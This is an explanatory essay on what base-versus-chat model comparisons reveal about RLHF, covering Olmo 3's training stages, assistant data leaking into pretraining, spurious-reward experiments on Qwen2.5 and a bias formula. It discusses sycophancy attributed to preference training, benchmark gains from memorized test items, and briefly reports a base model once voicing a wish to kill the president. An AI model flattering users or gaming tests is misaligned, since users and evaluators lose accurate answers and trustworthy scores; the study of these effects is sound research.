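# What comparisons of base and chat language models show about the effects of RLHF and instruction tuning

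## Base models, chat models and the training stages between them

Developers usually release a large language model in two versions. The base model continues text, so given the first half of a sentence, it produces a plausible second half. The chat model answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Developers make the chat model by training the base model further. The best-known part of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of the model's responses to train it. Researchers can run the same test on both versions and attribute any difference to the training in between. Much of what people believe about the effects of RLHF rests on such comparisons, but how much they can show depends on how developers trained each version before releasing it.

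Outsiders cannot find that out for most models. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because the institute published the weights, data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

### From raw text to the base checkpoint

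Training begins with next-token prediction. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure compares this forecast with the token that really came next, then adjusts the weights so that this token becomes a little more probable. Multiplying the forecasts along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

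$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This objective does not distinguish questions from answers, or polite replies from rude ones. The model learns whatever regularities help it predict the training text, so the choice of text determines which ones it learns. For Olmo 3, this first stage, pretraining proper, used 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and similar sources.

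In mid-training, the next stage, the developer keeps the same objective but switches to a smaller, selected mix of text, often while lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the total. The mix was weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and included some instructions and worked reasoning. Over mid-training, the 7B model rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on the composite mathematics score that Ettinger and colleagues use for base models, and from 19.8 to 31.9 on the code composite.

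A third stage trained the model to handle long documents, increasing the amount of text it can take in at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. This stage used another 50 billion tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B, about two thirds of them from the mid-training mix.

The institute saved the weights it calls Olmo 3 Base only after all this. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training, and a base checkpoint is the one that a developer releases as pretrained, before the stages it calls post-training. Because this definition depends on the developer's label, a base model may have been trained on more than raw web text, as Olmo 3 Base was.

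### From the base checkpoint to the chat checkpoint

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects example prompts with good responses and trains the model to imitate them, again by predicting tokens. Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, was trained on about 2.3 million such examples. Other language models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated the responses.

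Preference training comes next. In RLHF, people choose the best of two or more responses to the same prompt. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict these choices, then has the chat model generate responses and adjusts its weights to make those with high reward-model scores more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses pairs of one chosen and one rejected response, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's probabilities at the start of the stage.

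Olmo 3 uses DPO on preference pairs that involve little human feedback. For the Think model, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected response from a much smaller one in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the large model's response was better. For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, they added pairs that a GPT model had judged. They also tested whether the model would gain as much from imitating the chosen responses alone. Further SFT on those responses lowered a development checkpoint's average across ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs, starting from the same checkpoint, raised it to 72.9. Preference training can therefore teach a model something that imitating the same text does not, which is one reason to consider the two stages separately when asking what caused a behaviour.

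The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program checks each one, and the result is the reward. In the Olmo 3 recipe, each response is then weighted by its reward minus the average reward of its group. Suppose two of eight responses to a mathematics problem are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes the right responses more likely with a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones less likely with a weight of 0.25. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the weights are zero, and the procedure drops the group. The program compares mathematics answers with a reference, runs tests on code, and uses functions to check whether responses meet precise constraints in the instructions.

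General chat has no such check, so Ettinger and colleagues had a language model grade each response between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer. The final stage therefore uses judgements of quality as well as verifiable rewards, and those judgements make it overlap with what people mean by RLHF.

A chat checkpoint, also called an aligned or instruct model, is what a developer releases after instruction tuning and usually preference training. For the two 7B chat models, Ettinger and colleagues give these amounts:

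| Stage | What the model trains on | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text | 5.9 trillion tokens | Same |
| Mid-training | Selected text | 100 billion tokens | Same |
| Long-context extension | Long documents and mid-training text | 50 billion tokens | Same |
| SFT | Responses to imitate | 2.27 million examples | The Think examples, then 2.15 million more |
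| Preference training (DPO) | Chosen and rejected responses | 200,000 pairs | 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards from checks and a model judge | 105,000 prompts | 172,000 prompts |

SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct (last column) starts from the Think model after its own SFT, rather than from the base model, because this raised the average benchmark score by 3.3 points in a trial. The differences between Olmo 3 Base and Olmo 3 Instruct therefore reflect four training runs (SFT on reasoning, SFT on direct answers, DPO and reinforcement learning), of which only DPO is preference training.

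A lineage is a series of checkpoints that descend from one base model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) count 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints at the 7B size: the base, three each for Think and Instruct, and six in a lineage named RL-Zero. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, without SFT or preference training, so they help separate the effects of the stages.

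Other developers run much the same sequence. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo Team's report on the previous generation, already describes using specialized data late in pretraining, followed by SFT, DPO and RLVR. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining, SFT and preference training as the common core of current pipelines, and mid-training and RLVR as additions that some developers make. For example, the small open model SmolLM3 had preference training but no reinforcement learning after it.

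### Asking a base model a question

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints two templates in full. The LLaDA-8B template starts with an opening marker and a header that labels the user's turn, followed by the message and an end-of-turn marker. It then adds a header for the assistant's turn, which the model fills in. The Dream-7B template uses different markers and puts a standing instruction before the user's turn, telling the model that it is a helpful assistant.

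The markers are usually special tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary that do not appear in ordinary text. A model that has not been trained on them cannot continue sensibly from them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, a 2026 paper on the internal features of language models, reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced only gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts.

Developers sometimes deliberately keep the markers out of the base model. In short trial runs of mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues tried instruction data with and without these special tokens. With them, the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The model could still do arithmetic, but it had begun to scatter the markers through its output, and the scoring script could mostly no longer find the answers. With a template written in ordinary text, the score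 was 46.02. The team chose to separate messages with blank lines in mid-training and leave the template for SFT.

Researchers therefore have to present the question to base models in another form. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gives instruction-tuned models a direct question and base models a statement to complete. Yang and colleagues use a plain question-and-answer layout for their base checkpoints. Both choices are reasonable, but they change the prompt along with the model, so a difference in the output can come from either.

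In the Qwen3 experiment, after the chat format failed, the base model received each question behind a short plain-text instruction to answer it, while the chat model kept its template. On prompts that asked for introspection, the word "philosophy" appeared at a rate of 34 per cent in the chat model and below the noise floor of about 9 per cent in the base model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* acknowledges that this comparison mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the template. The paper did not use the cleaner design it describes, which is to show the base model a few worked examples in a matching format.

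How much the prompt format matters depends on what is being measured. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 by how closely their preferences between paired items follow a reference ordering. The instruction-tuned version followed the ordering more closely at every size, both when the two versions received the same plain prompt and when they both received the chat template. But the template made the measured margin of the 3B and 7B instruction-tuned models much larger. *As a Language Model* (2026) tests both base and chat models with and without the template to separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the format.

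### The inference

Many of these comparisons are used to argue that RLHF caused X, on the grounds that the chat model shows X and the base model does not.

Comparing a base model with its chat version would isolate the effect of RLHF if the base model had never been trained on text that makes a model behave like an assistant, and if RLHF were the only later training. Olmo 3 meets neither condition. Its mid-training included instructions, and its Instruct model went through four further training runs, none of which was RLHF in the literal sense.

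Four well-known findings depend on this inference. The first is that RLHF ruins calibration, the agreement between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right. The second is that preference training causes mode collapse, a large loss of variety among a model's outputs to the same prompt. The third is that preference training causes sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answer or judgement towards what the user says or appears to want. The fourth is that fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse by creating a refusal direction. This is a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that separates harmful from harmless requests, and refusal depends on it.

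Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) repeat the calibration claim in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a position paper without new experiments. They write that "instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration", under a heading that applies this to post-training in general, and cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a model from March 2023. Their use of an old source is understandable, because they found no calibration results in the public reports and model cards of nine more recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3. In the same passage, they cite an older study by Sharma and colleagues for the claim that RLHF can increase sycophancy.

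Two groups that have worked with whole lineages criticize this habit of attribution. Yang and colleagues observe that the literature most often attributes sycophancy to preference training but rarely tests the claim against earlier stages. Karouzos and colleagues found that earlier papers attributed reduced variety of outputs to DPO for stories, the reward step for creative tasks, and SFT for reasoning. They say none of those papers had separated the effect of the training method from that of the training data.

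For each of the four findings, then, we need to establish how much of the behaviour was already in the base checkpoint and which of the later stages produced the rest.

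## How assistant data gets into base models

A base checkpoint can behave like a chat model before any post-training if its training text included assistant data, meaning text formatted as instructions and responses, or text that a chat model wrote or selected. A checkpoint trained on assistant data is called a contaminated base, though the term doesn't imply wrongdoing. Developers often add this data on purpose because it improves the model. They also collect some of it with web pages, and add more when they use one model to rewrite or filter the next model's training text.

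### Instructions added on purpose

Alibaba's 2024 report on Qwen2 states that the Qwen team included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" in pretraining, as it had for earlier Qwen models, to improve instruction following and the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. The statement does not include a token count.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, observe that technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. Besides Qwen, they list Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo as models whose developers put instruction data into pretraining. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining datasets to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 by testing candidate mixes on benchmarks, which can favour text that resembles the tests even if nobody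 adds instruction data.

For Olmo 3 it is possible to count. Ettinger and colleagues list the contents of the 100-billion-token mid-training mix, including these sources of instructions and reasoning traces (the working that a model writes out before its answer):

| Source in the mid-training mix | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Flan, a collection of tasks rewritten as instructions | 5.0 billion |
| Tulu 3 SFT, a supervised fine-tuning set | 1.1 billion |
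| QwQ reasoning traces | 1.87 billion |
| General reasoning mix | 1.87 billion |
| Llama Nemotron reasoning traces | 1.25 billion |
| OpenThoughts2 reasoning traces | 1.25 billion |
| Gemini reasoning traces | 0.25 billion |
| Program-verifiable problems | 0.16 billion |

These add up to about 12.7 billion tokens, or one token in eight. That is only about 0.2 per cent of all pretraining, but the model is trained on this text near the end, and on more of it in the long-context stage. Some of the material comes from the previous generation, including the Flan portion, which is labelled "Dolmino 1" after the mid-training mix in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*.

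According to *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's developers pretrained MiMo-7B partly on text from advanced reasoning models, which wrote analyses of scientific texts and solved mathematics and coding problems. They left the solved problems out of the first stage of pretraining. In preliminary experiments, they could repeat synthetic reasoning text many times without overfitting, which was not true of other data.

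A more recent example is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. AI Engineer's *The Base Model is Dead* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee AI, points to three categories of Nemotron's pretraining text whose names begin with "SFT". These are conversations and question-answer pairs, the kind of data developers used to keep for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Singh argues that the names of the training stages have become less informative because the same data can now appear in any stage.

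### Chatbot text collected from the web

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and people soon began posting its answers on forums, blogs and code repositories. Developers who collect web pages after that date also collect those posts unless they take steps to exclude them. Some of the posts are entire conversations in which a chatbot declines requests or describes itself as an AI.

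It is mostly unknown how much chatbot text any particular base model was trained on. Counting it requires access to the training data, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the data behind most recent models is not public. The Olmo corpora are public, but the chatbot text in them is not labeled, so a count would depend on how well a detector can tell it from human writing. An estimate for the whole web would not answer the question either, because developers discard most of what they crawl, and their quality filters might remove chatbot text more or less often than human text.

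### Text that models wrote, rephrased or filtered

The Qwen2 report also describes using earlier Qwen models to filter out low-quality text and to write new pretraining data. Some traits of one generation can therefore pass to the next through its base model.

Rephrasing is a milder version of the same thing. The developer takes a passage, has a model write several versions with the same content, and trains on all of them, so that each fact appears several times in different words. In his talk, Singh reported that Arcee did this at web scale for Trinity Large, and he cited Kimi K2 as a larger example. The facts still come from people, but because a model phrases them, a base checkpoint could learn from such text how chat models write, even if its corpus contained no instructions.

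Filtering can change what a model learns even though it adds no text to the corpus. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the pretraining data "to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe utterances". Suppose a corpus contains ten replies to a harmful request, and eight comply while two decline. If the filter removes six of the compliant replies, half of the remaining replies decline. The model will then predict a refusal more often, although no refusals were added. (A later section covers whether base models do refuse.) Google does not specify whether a chat model or a simpler classifier did the filtering. Filtered text counts as assistant data here only if a chat model selected it, but the effect on the proportions would be the same with either filter.

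### A developer that tried to keep it out

Microsoft took the opposite approach with MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model released in 2026. In its technical report, Microsoft AI (2026) says it chose not to use synthetic data in pretraining and trained on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed "human-generated data". Bouchard, in *Microsoft Says MAI-Thinking-1 Was Not Distilled From Another LLM*, adds that the company filtered AI-generated content out of its sources. It also left Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models and datasets, out of its crawl because it could not trust the content there.

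The exclusion has limits. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, reports a further 3.55 trillion tokens of mid-training and describes the data for both phases as "primarily" human-generated, which is a weaker claim. Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1* page states that supervised fine-tuning used model-generated responses. According to Kili Technology, a data vendor, a Qwen model judged the quality of the code. If so, another developer's model helped select human-written text.

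Other developers disclose much less. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the source of the calibration claim, does not explain how the company built its training set. The Qwen team published no comparable account of the data for Qwen1.5, though its later remark about "previous Qwen models" implies that Qwen1.5 was also trained on instructions. Assistant data could have entered such models by any of these routes, and outsiders cannot rule any of them out from the documentation.

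### What assistant data does to a base model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that these practices affect test results. They compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To separate the effect of newer training practices from that of sheer computing power, they fitted this equation:

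$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used for pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, $r$ is the chance score, and $\epsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ measures the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

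They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each test. The advantage fell to half a percentage point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. They also reproduced the gap by fine-tuning only some of the older models, which then led the rest by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K.

Memorized test questions could not easily explain this. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by its probability as a continuation, but they did when the same questions were presented as multiple choice. The newer models had learned the form of the task. The study cannot separate the effect of instruction data from that of other text that resembles a test, but it shows that base checkpoints from 2022 and 2024 are different kinds of starting point.

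A smaller experiment varies only the pretraining data. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model trained entirely on a synthetic corpus called SYNTH, and two otherwise identical models, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. The two comparison models could not produce valid multiple-choice answers without post-training. Even after fine-tuning on about 140,000 conversations and practice questions, they trailed the SYNTH model by 16 to 17 points on multiple choice and by 11 to 14 on open-ended tasks. The SYNTH model did not need a second stage to learn to follow instructions, because instruction following was already part of the text it was trained to predict.

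Assistant data can also show up in how a base model responds to a chat template. The base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B works normally inside its family's template, while the Gemma 2 9B base mostly repeats the instruction or produces nonsense when given Gemma's. Base models within the Qwen family also differ, since Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish in the test described earlier.

DeepSeek-V3.1-Base tolerates the chat format and can also clearly write in the voice of a chatbot, even that of a particular product. In an informal test, it answered a question about making money quickly, wrapped in chat markup, with a numbered list of side jobs and a closing reminder to put safety first. When the prompt was Python code that appeared to call Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model filled in a reply that included "I'm an AI language model, so I don't have personal wishes". These outputs were hand-picked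 from two to ten attempts each, mainly to avoid odd formatting, so they don't show how often the model responds this way. In one of about thirty outputs, it instead expressed a wish to kill the president.

### Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5

Research on reasoning provides the clearest case of published results that depended on the base model. In early 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised fine-tuning. During training, the responses grew longer and the model began to re-examine and correct its own work, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Other groups tried to reproduce this on smaller models, most often Qwen2.5. They credited the training with whatever the base model seemed to lack, as in the argument about RLHF.

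In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no template. They had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. Llama and DeepSeek models did so more often when given a suitable template, as one would expect of models that mainly continue text.

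Liu and colleagues then scored the Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks with different prompt formats. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Prompt format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples first | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Template used for R1-Zero | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The Qwen2.5-Math base model did about 60 per cent better when given a bare question than when given worked examples, the traditional way to get an answer out of a base model. Its pretraining had used question-answer pairs from chat-model data. Liu and colleagues hypothesised that Alibaba had joined each question to its answer and trained the model on the combined text, which would make the base model similar to one after SFT. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) similarly attributes the instruction following and self-checking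 of Qwen2.5 base models to synthetic data in pretraining.

DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, had the lowest answering rate without a template, and Liu and colleagues called it "nearly pure". But when given the R1-Zero template, it wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. Such "aha moments" were therefore already present in the base model, although they became more frequent after training.

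#### Rewards without information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, pushed the question to an extreme. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, which compares rewards within a group of responses, as the Olmo 3 recipe does. They kept everything else the same but replaced the correct reward with increasingly poor ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. These were the gains afterwards:

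| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss achieved almost three quarters of the improvement that correct rewards did. They rarely helped other model families. OLMo 2 7B improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Llama models gained little or got worse with spurious ones. Shao and colleagues also reran two published methods, one that trains on majority votes and one that trains on a single example. Both consistently improved Qwen models but often failed on other families. A researcher who had tested either method only on Qwen2.5 would have credited it with an effect that depended largely on the base model.

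Shao and colleagues pointed to code reasoning as the skill Qwen had learned and the other models had not. In code reasoning, the model writes a Python program as part of its solution and predicts the output without running the code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65 per cent of its answers before training. It got 60.9 per cent of those answers right, against 28.0 per cent of the rest. During training with random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually rose to 95.6 per cent.

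They also induced the habit without training, by making each response begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 36.8 to 15.2. They conjectured that Qwen2.5-Math had read many worked solutions containing code during pretraining. But the habit cannot fully explain the gains from training, because when they rewarded only responses without Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared while the gain from rewarding wrong answers remained on MATH-500.

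#### How random rewards could help

Pure noise should push every token's probability up as often as down, so it is hard to see how it could strengthen any habit. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that keeps probabilities from moving too far in one update. With a common setting, clipping cancels further increases once a token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and further decreases once it falls below 0.8 times that value. Changes that would move the probability back towards its old value are not cancelled.

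*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the correction that would push it down never starts. If it falls below its lower limit of 0.68, a correction pushes it back up, so on average its probability rises. A token at 0.5 can cross both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so the corrections roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore make the model more likely to do what it was already very likely to do.

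Shao and colleagues tested this by removing clipping in three ways. Without clipping, the steady rise in accuracy and code reasoning did not appear over 650 training steps, although some runs improved or declined by chance.

Wu and colleagues accept that clipping has this effect but think it amplifies the model's recall of the test instead. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and answered 53.6 per cent of the problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

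This is contamination in the more familiar sense, where test questions leak into training data. It is a separate issue from assistant data getting into training data, though a web page containing a problem and its worked solution could cause both.

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on these expressions, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers over right ones made performance collapse. They concluded that memorization, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. The evidence for memorization is strong, but the new test also differed from MATH-500 in other ways. It used long bare calculations instead of word problems, and it gave partial credit for close answers because exact ones were so rare.

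#### How much of the gain was real

Some of the improvement may be recovery from a bad prompt. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4 per cent before training, using Qwen's official system prompt, and the gain from random rewards brings that to 70.8 per cent. But Liu and colleagues got 69.0 per cent on the same benchmark from the untrained model just by removing the template. The two groups' settings were not identical, so the comparison is only approximate. Wu and colleagues made the comparison within their own experiments and found that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template.

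Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported starting scores well below the official scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly tested. Correct rewards seem to have taught Qwen something more, since they brought its score to 78.5 per cent.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a third explanation, summarized in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards. According to the review, the 2025 paper argues that the bias from clipping is too small to teach anything, and that models outside the Qwen family can also gain from random rewards. On this view, the effect depends on how good the model already is, because a strong model produces few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. The review treats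 the question as open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

#### The same test along one lineage

The most informative follow-up uses OLMo 2, whose public checkpoints allow comparison before and after mid-training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained these checkpoints on newly generated grade-school math problems. For checkpoints from early in pretraining, even correct rewards did little. For later pretraining checkpoints, correct rewards worked but random ones remained weak. For checkpoints taken after mid-training began, some runs with random rewards made large gains.

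They then took the last checkpoint from general pretraining and one from just 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They had each checkpoint generate a set of responses, assigned the responses random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination. When trained on the earlier checkpoint's responses, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the mid-trained one gained 4.5. When trained on the mid-trained checkpoint's responses, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points. Both checkpoints learned from the same responses and rewards, so the number of wrong answers a model produces cannot explain the difference between them. The results varied a great deal between runs, and the best mid-trained run went from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent.

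In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. A checkpoint from later in mid-training still raised its score on real problems from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent if the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, its score never exceeded 23 per cent. The instruction alone was enough to bring out behaviour that random rewards could reinforce, as one would expect if mid-training had taught the model to respond to instructions.

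These results are evidence against memorization as a complete explanation, since the problems were new. They also cast some doubt on the claim that OLMo 2 does not respond to random rewards, though Shao and colleagues used harder problems and Mao and colleagues highlight their best runs. The results cannot show which part of mid-training mattered, because the mix included mathematics and other selected text as well as instructions.

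Under each of the rival explanations, the gain from random rewards depends on what the base model had already learned, which its test score may not reveal. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5 per cent on synthetic arithmetic. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best run from the other reached 55 per cent. A researcher who compared only the scores before and after training would have attributed both gains entirely to reinforcement learning.

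### Judging a particular checkpoint

The best evidence of whether a base model is contaminated with assistant data is the training text itself. Olmo 3's mid-training data, for example, is public and contains instructions. A developer's statement that it included assistant data is nearly as good for showing that the data was present, but it may omit the amount and format, as the Qwen2 report does. Statements that such data was excluded are less reliable, because their accuracy depends on how well the filters worked.

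Where no documents show what a model was trained on, a behavioural test can provide evidence if it has a suitable control. Wu and colleagues' completion test is convincing because the model reproduced old problems but not new ones. The same method would work for assistant data. A researcher could show a base model the first part of each response in a public fine-tuning set, then do the same with responses written after the model's release. If the model often completed the old responses word for word but almost never the new ones, it was very probably trained on that set. If it completed neither, that would prove little, since a model can learn from text without memorizing it.

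A base model answering every question without a template is weaker evidence that it was trained on instruction data, because it could also have learned the pattern from questions and answers in textbooks and forums. The suspicion is well founded for Qwen2.5 because its developers are also known to have used instruction data. The answering rate alone would not be enough to establish this for a model with no documentation.

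A training cutoff after November 2022, high benchmark scores, or a helpful reply to a prompt that labels the next speaker as an assistant is reason to suspect, but not to conclude, that a base model was trained on assistant data. A model trained on enough fiction and interviews can produce such a reply without it. The replies in which DeepSeek-V3.1-Base describes itself as an AI language model are stronger evidence, because people rarely describe themselves that way. But they don't show whether the model learned this from stray web pages or from data that its developers added.

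A base model that doesn't behave like an assistant may still be contaminated with assistant data. Olmo 3 Base was trained on billions of tokens of such data, but without the chat markers, so it may be unable to interpret a chat template.

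## What the difference between a base and a chat model measures

Released base and chat checkpoints rarely meet the conditions for isolating the effect of RLHF. Simple algebra shows how far the difference between them can be from that effect, and in which direction.

### The wanted effect and the observed one

Let $f$ be a score for some behaviour, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses. Let $B_0$ be a base model trained without assistant data, and let $B_c$ be the contaminated base, which is the same model except that its training text included some. Let $P$ be the post-training, so that $P(B_0)$ is the chat model it produces from $B_0$. Then:

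$$\text{wanted}=f(P(B_0))-f(B_0)$$

$$\text{observed}=f(P(B_c))-f(B_c)$$

Subtracting the wanted effect from the observed one and regrouping the terms gives the bias:

$$\text{bias}=\underbrace{[f(P(B_c))-f(P(B_0))]}_{\text{chat gap}}-\underbrace{[f(B_c)-f(B_0)]}_{\text{base gap}}$$

The base gap is how much contamination changes the base model. The chat gap is the difference that remains after the contaminated and uncontaminated base models go through the same post-training. If the two gaps are equal, the bias is zero, because contamination has shifted the base and chat models by the same amount. If post-training removes the difference between the base models, the chat gap is zero and the bias is the base gap with its sign reversed.

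Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. The observed difference correctly shows what one developer's post-training did to that developer's own base. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) makes a similar distinction in medicine, between the effect of assigning patients to a treatment under the conditions of the trial and the effect of the treatment they actually received. General claims about what RLHF does to a language model concern the effect of the treatment received, so they need $B_0$.

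A perfectly clean $B_0$ may not exist, since web text has always contained some questions with good answers. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, accepts that the data does not sharply separate base from instruction-tuned models. It argues that they still differ because pretraining does not deliberately exclude wrong answers and faulty reasoning, while post-training selects for correct ones. In practice, $B_0$ and $B_c$ are two points on a scale, and the formula applies to any pair of points on it.

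### Two examples with invented numbers

The figures in this table are made up. In both columns, post-training brings the two base models to the same final score, so the chat gap is zero.

| | Refusal rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base without assistant data, $f(B_0)$ | 10% | 0.06 |
| Contaminated base, $f(B_c)$ | 50% | 0.02 |
| Chat model made from either | 90% | 0.10 |
| Wanted effect | 80 points | 0.04 |
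| Observed effect | 40 points | 0.08 |
| Bias | −40 points | +0.04 |

In the refusal column, the contaminated base model has already learned from assistant data to decline half of the harmful requests, so post-training appears to add only 40 points, which is half of its real effect.

A lower calibration error is better. In this column, training on questions and answers has lowered the contaminated base model's error, which widens the gap between it and the chat model. As a result, post-training appears to raise the error by 0.08 instead of 0.04.

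One formula covers both cases. Suppose contamination moves the base a fraction $c$ of the way towards the chat model, and the chat gap is zero. Then:

$$\text{observed}=(1-c)\times\text{wanted}$$

For refusal, $c$ is 0.5, which halves the measured effect. For calibration, $c$ is −1 because the base has moved the same distance in the opposite direction, so the measured effect doubles. If $c$ were greater than 1, the contaminated base would have moved further than the chat model in the same direction, and the measured effect would change sign.

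### Why contamination favours one claim over the other

Most assistant data resembles what chat models produce, so $c$ probably lies between 0 and 1 for most behaviours. In that range, contamination makes the claim that RLHF caused a behaviour look weaker than it should, and the claim that the behaviour was already in the base model look stronger. In the refusal example, the researcher finds that the base model refuses 50 per cent of the time, when a clean one would have refused 10 per cent. A large difference between the released models is therefore good evidence that post-training had an effect, but finding a small one does little to show that the model learned the behaviour from ordinary text.

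A recent example of the second kind of claim comes from *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026). The paper looks for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that most affect sycophantic agreement. Seven of the ten strongest heads in the model's early group were the same in the base and instruction-tuned checkpoints, as were nine of the ten strongest in its late group. The paper concludes that post-training did not install the mechanism from scratch. This conclusion is sound for this pair of checkpoints, but it doesn't establish whether the base model learned the mechanism from human writing or from assistant data.

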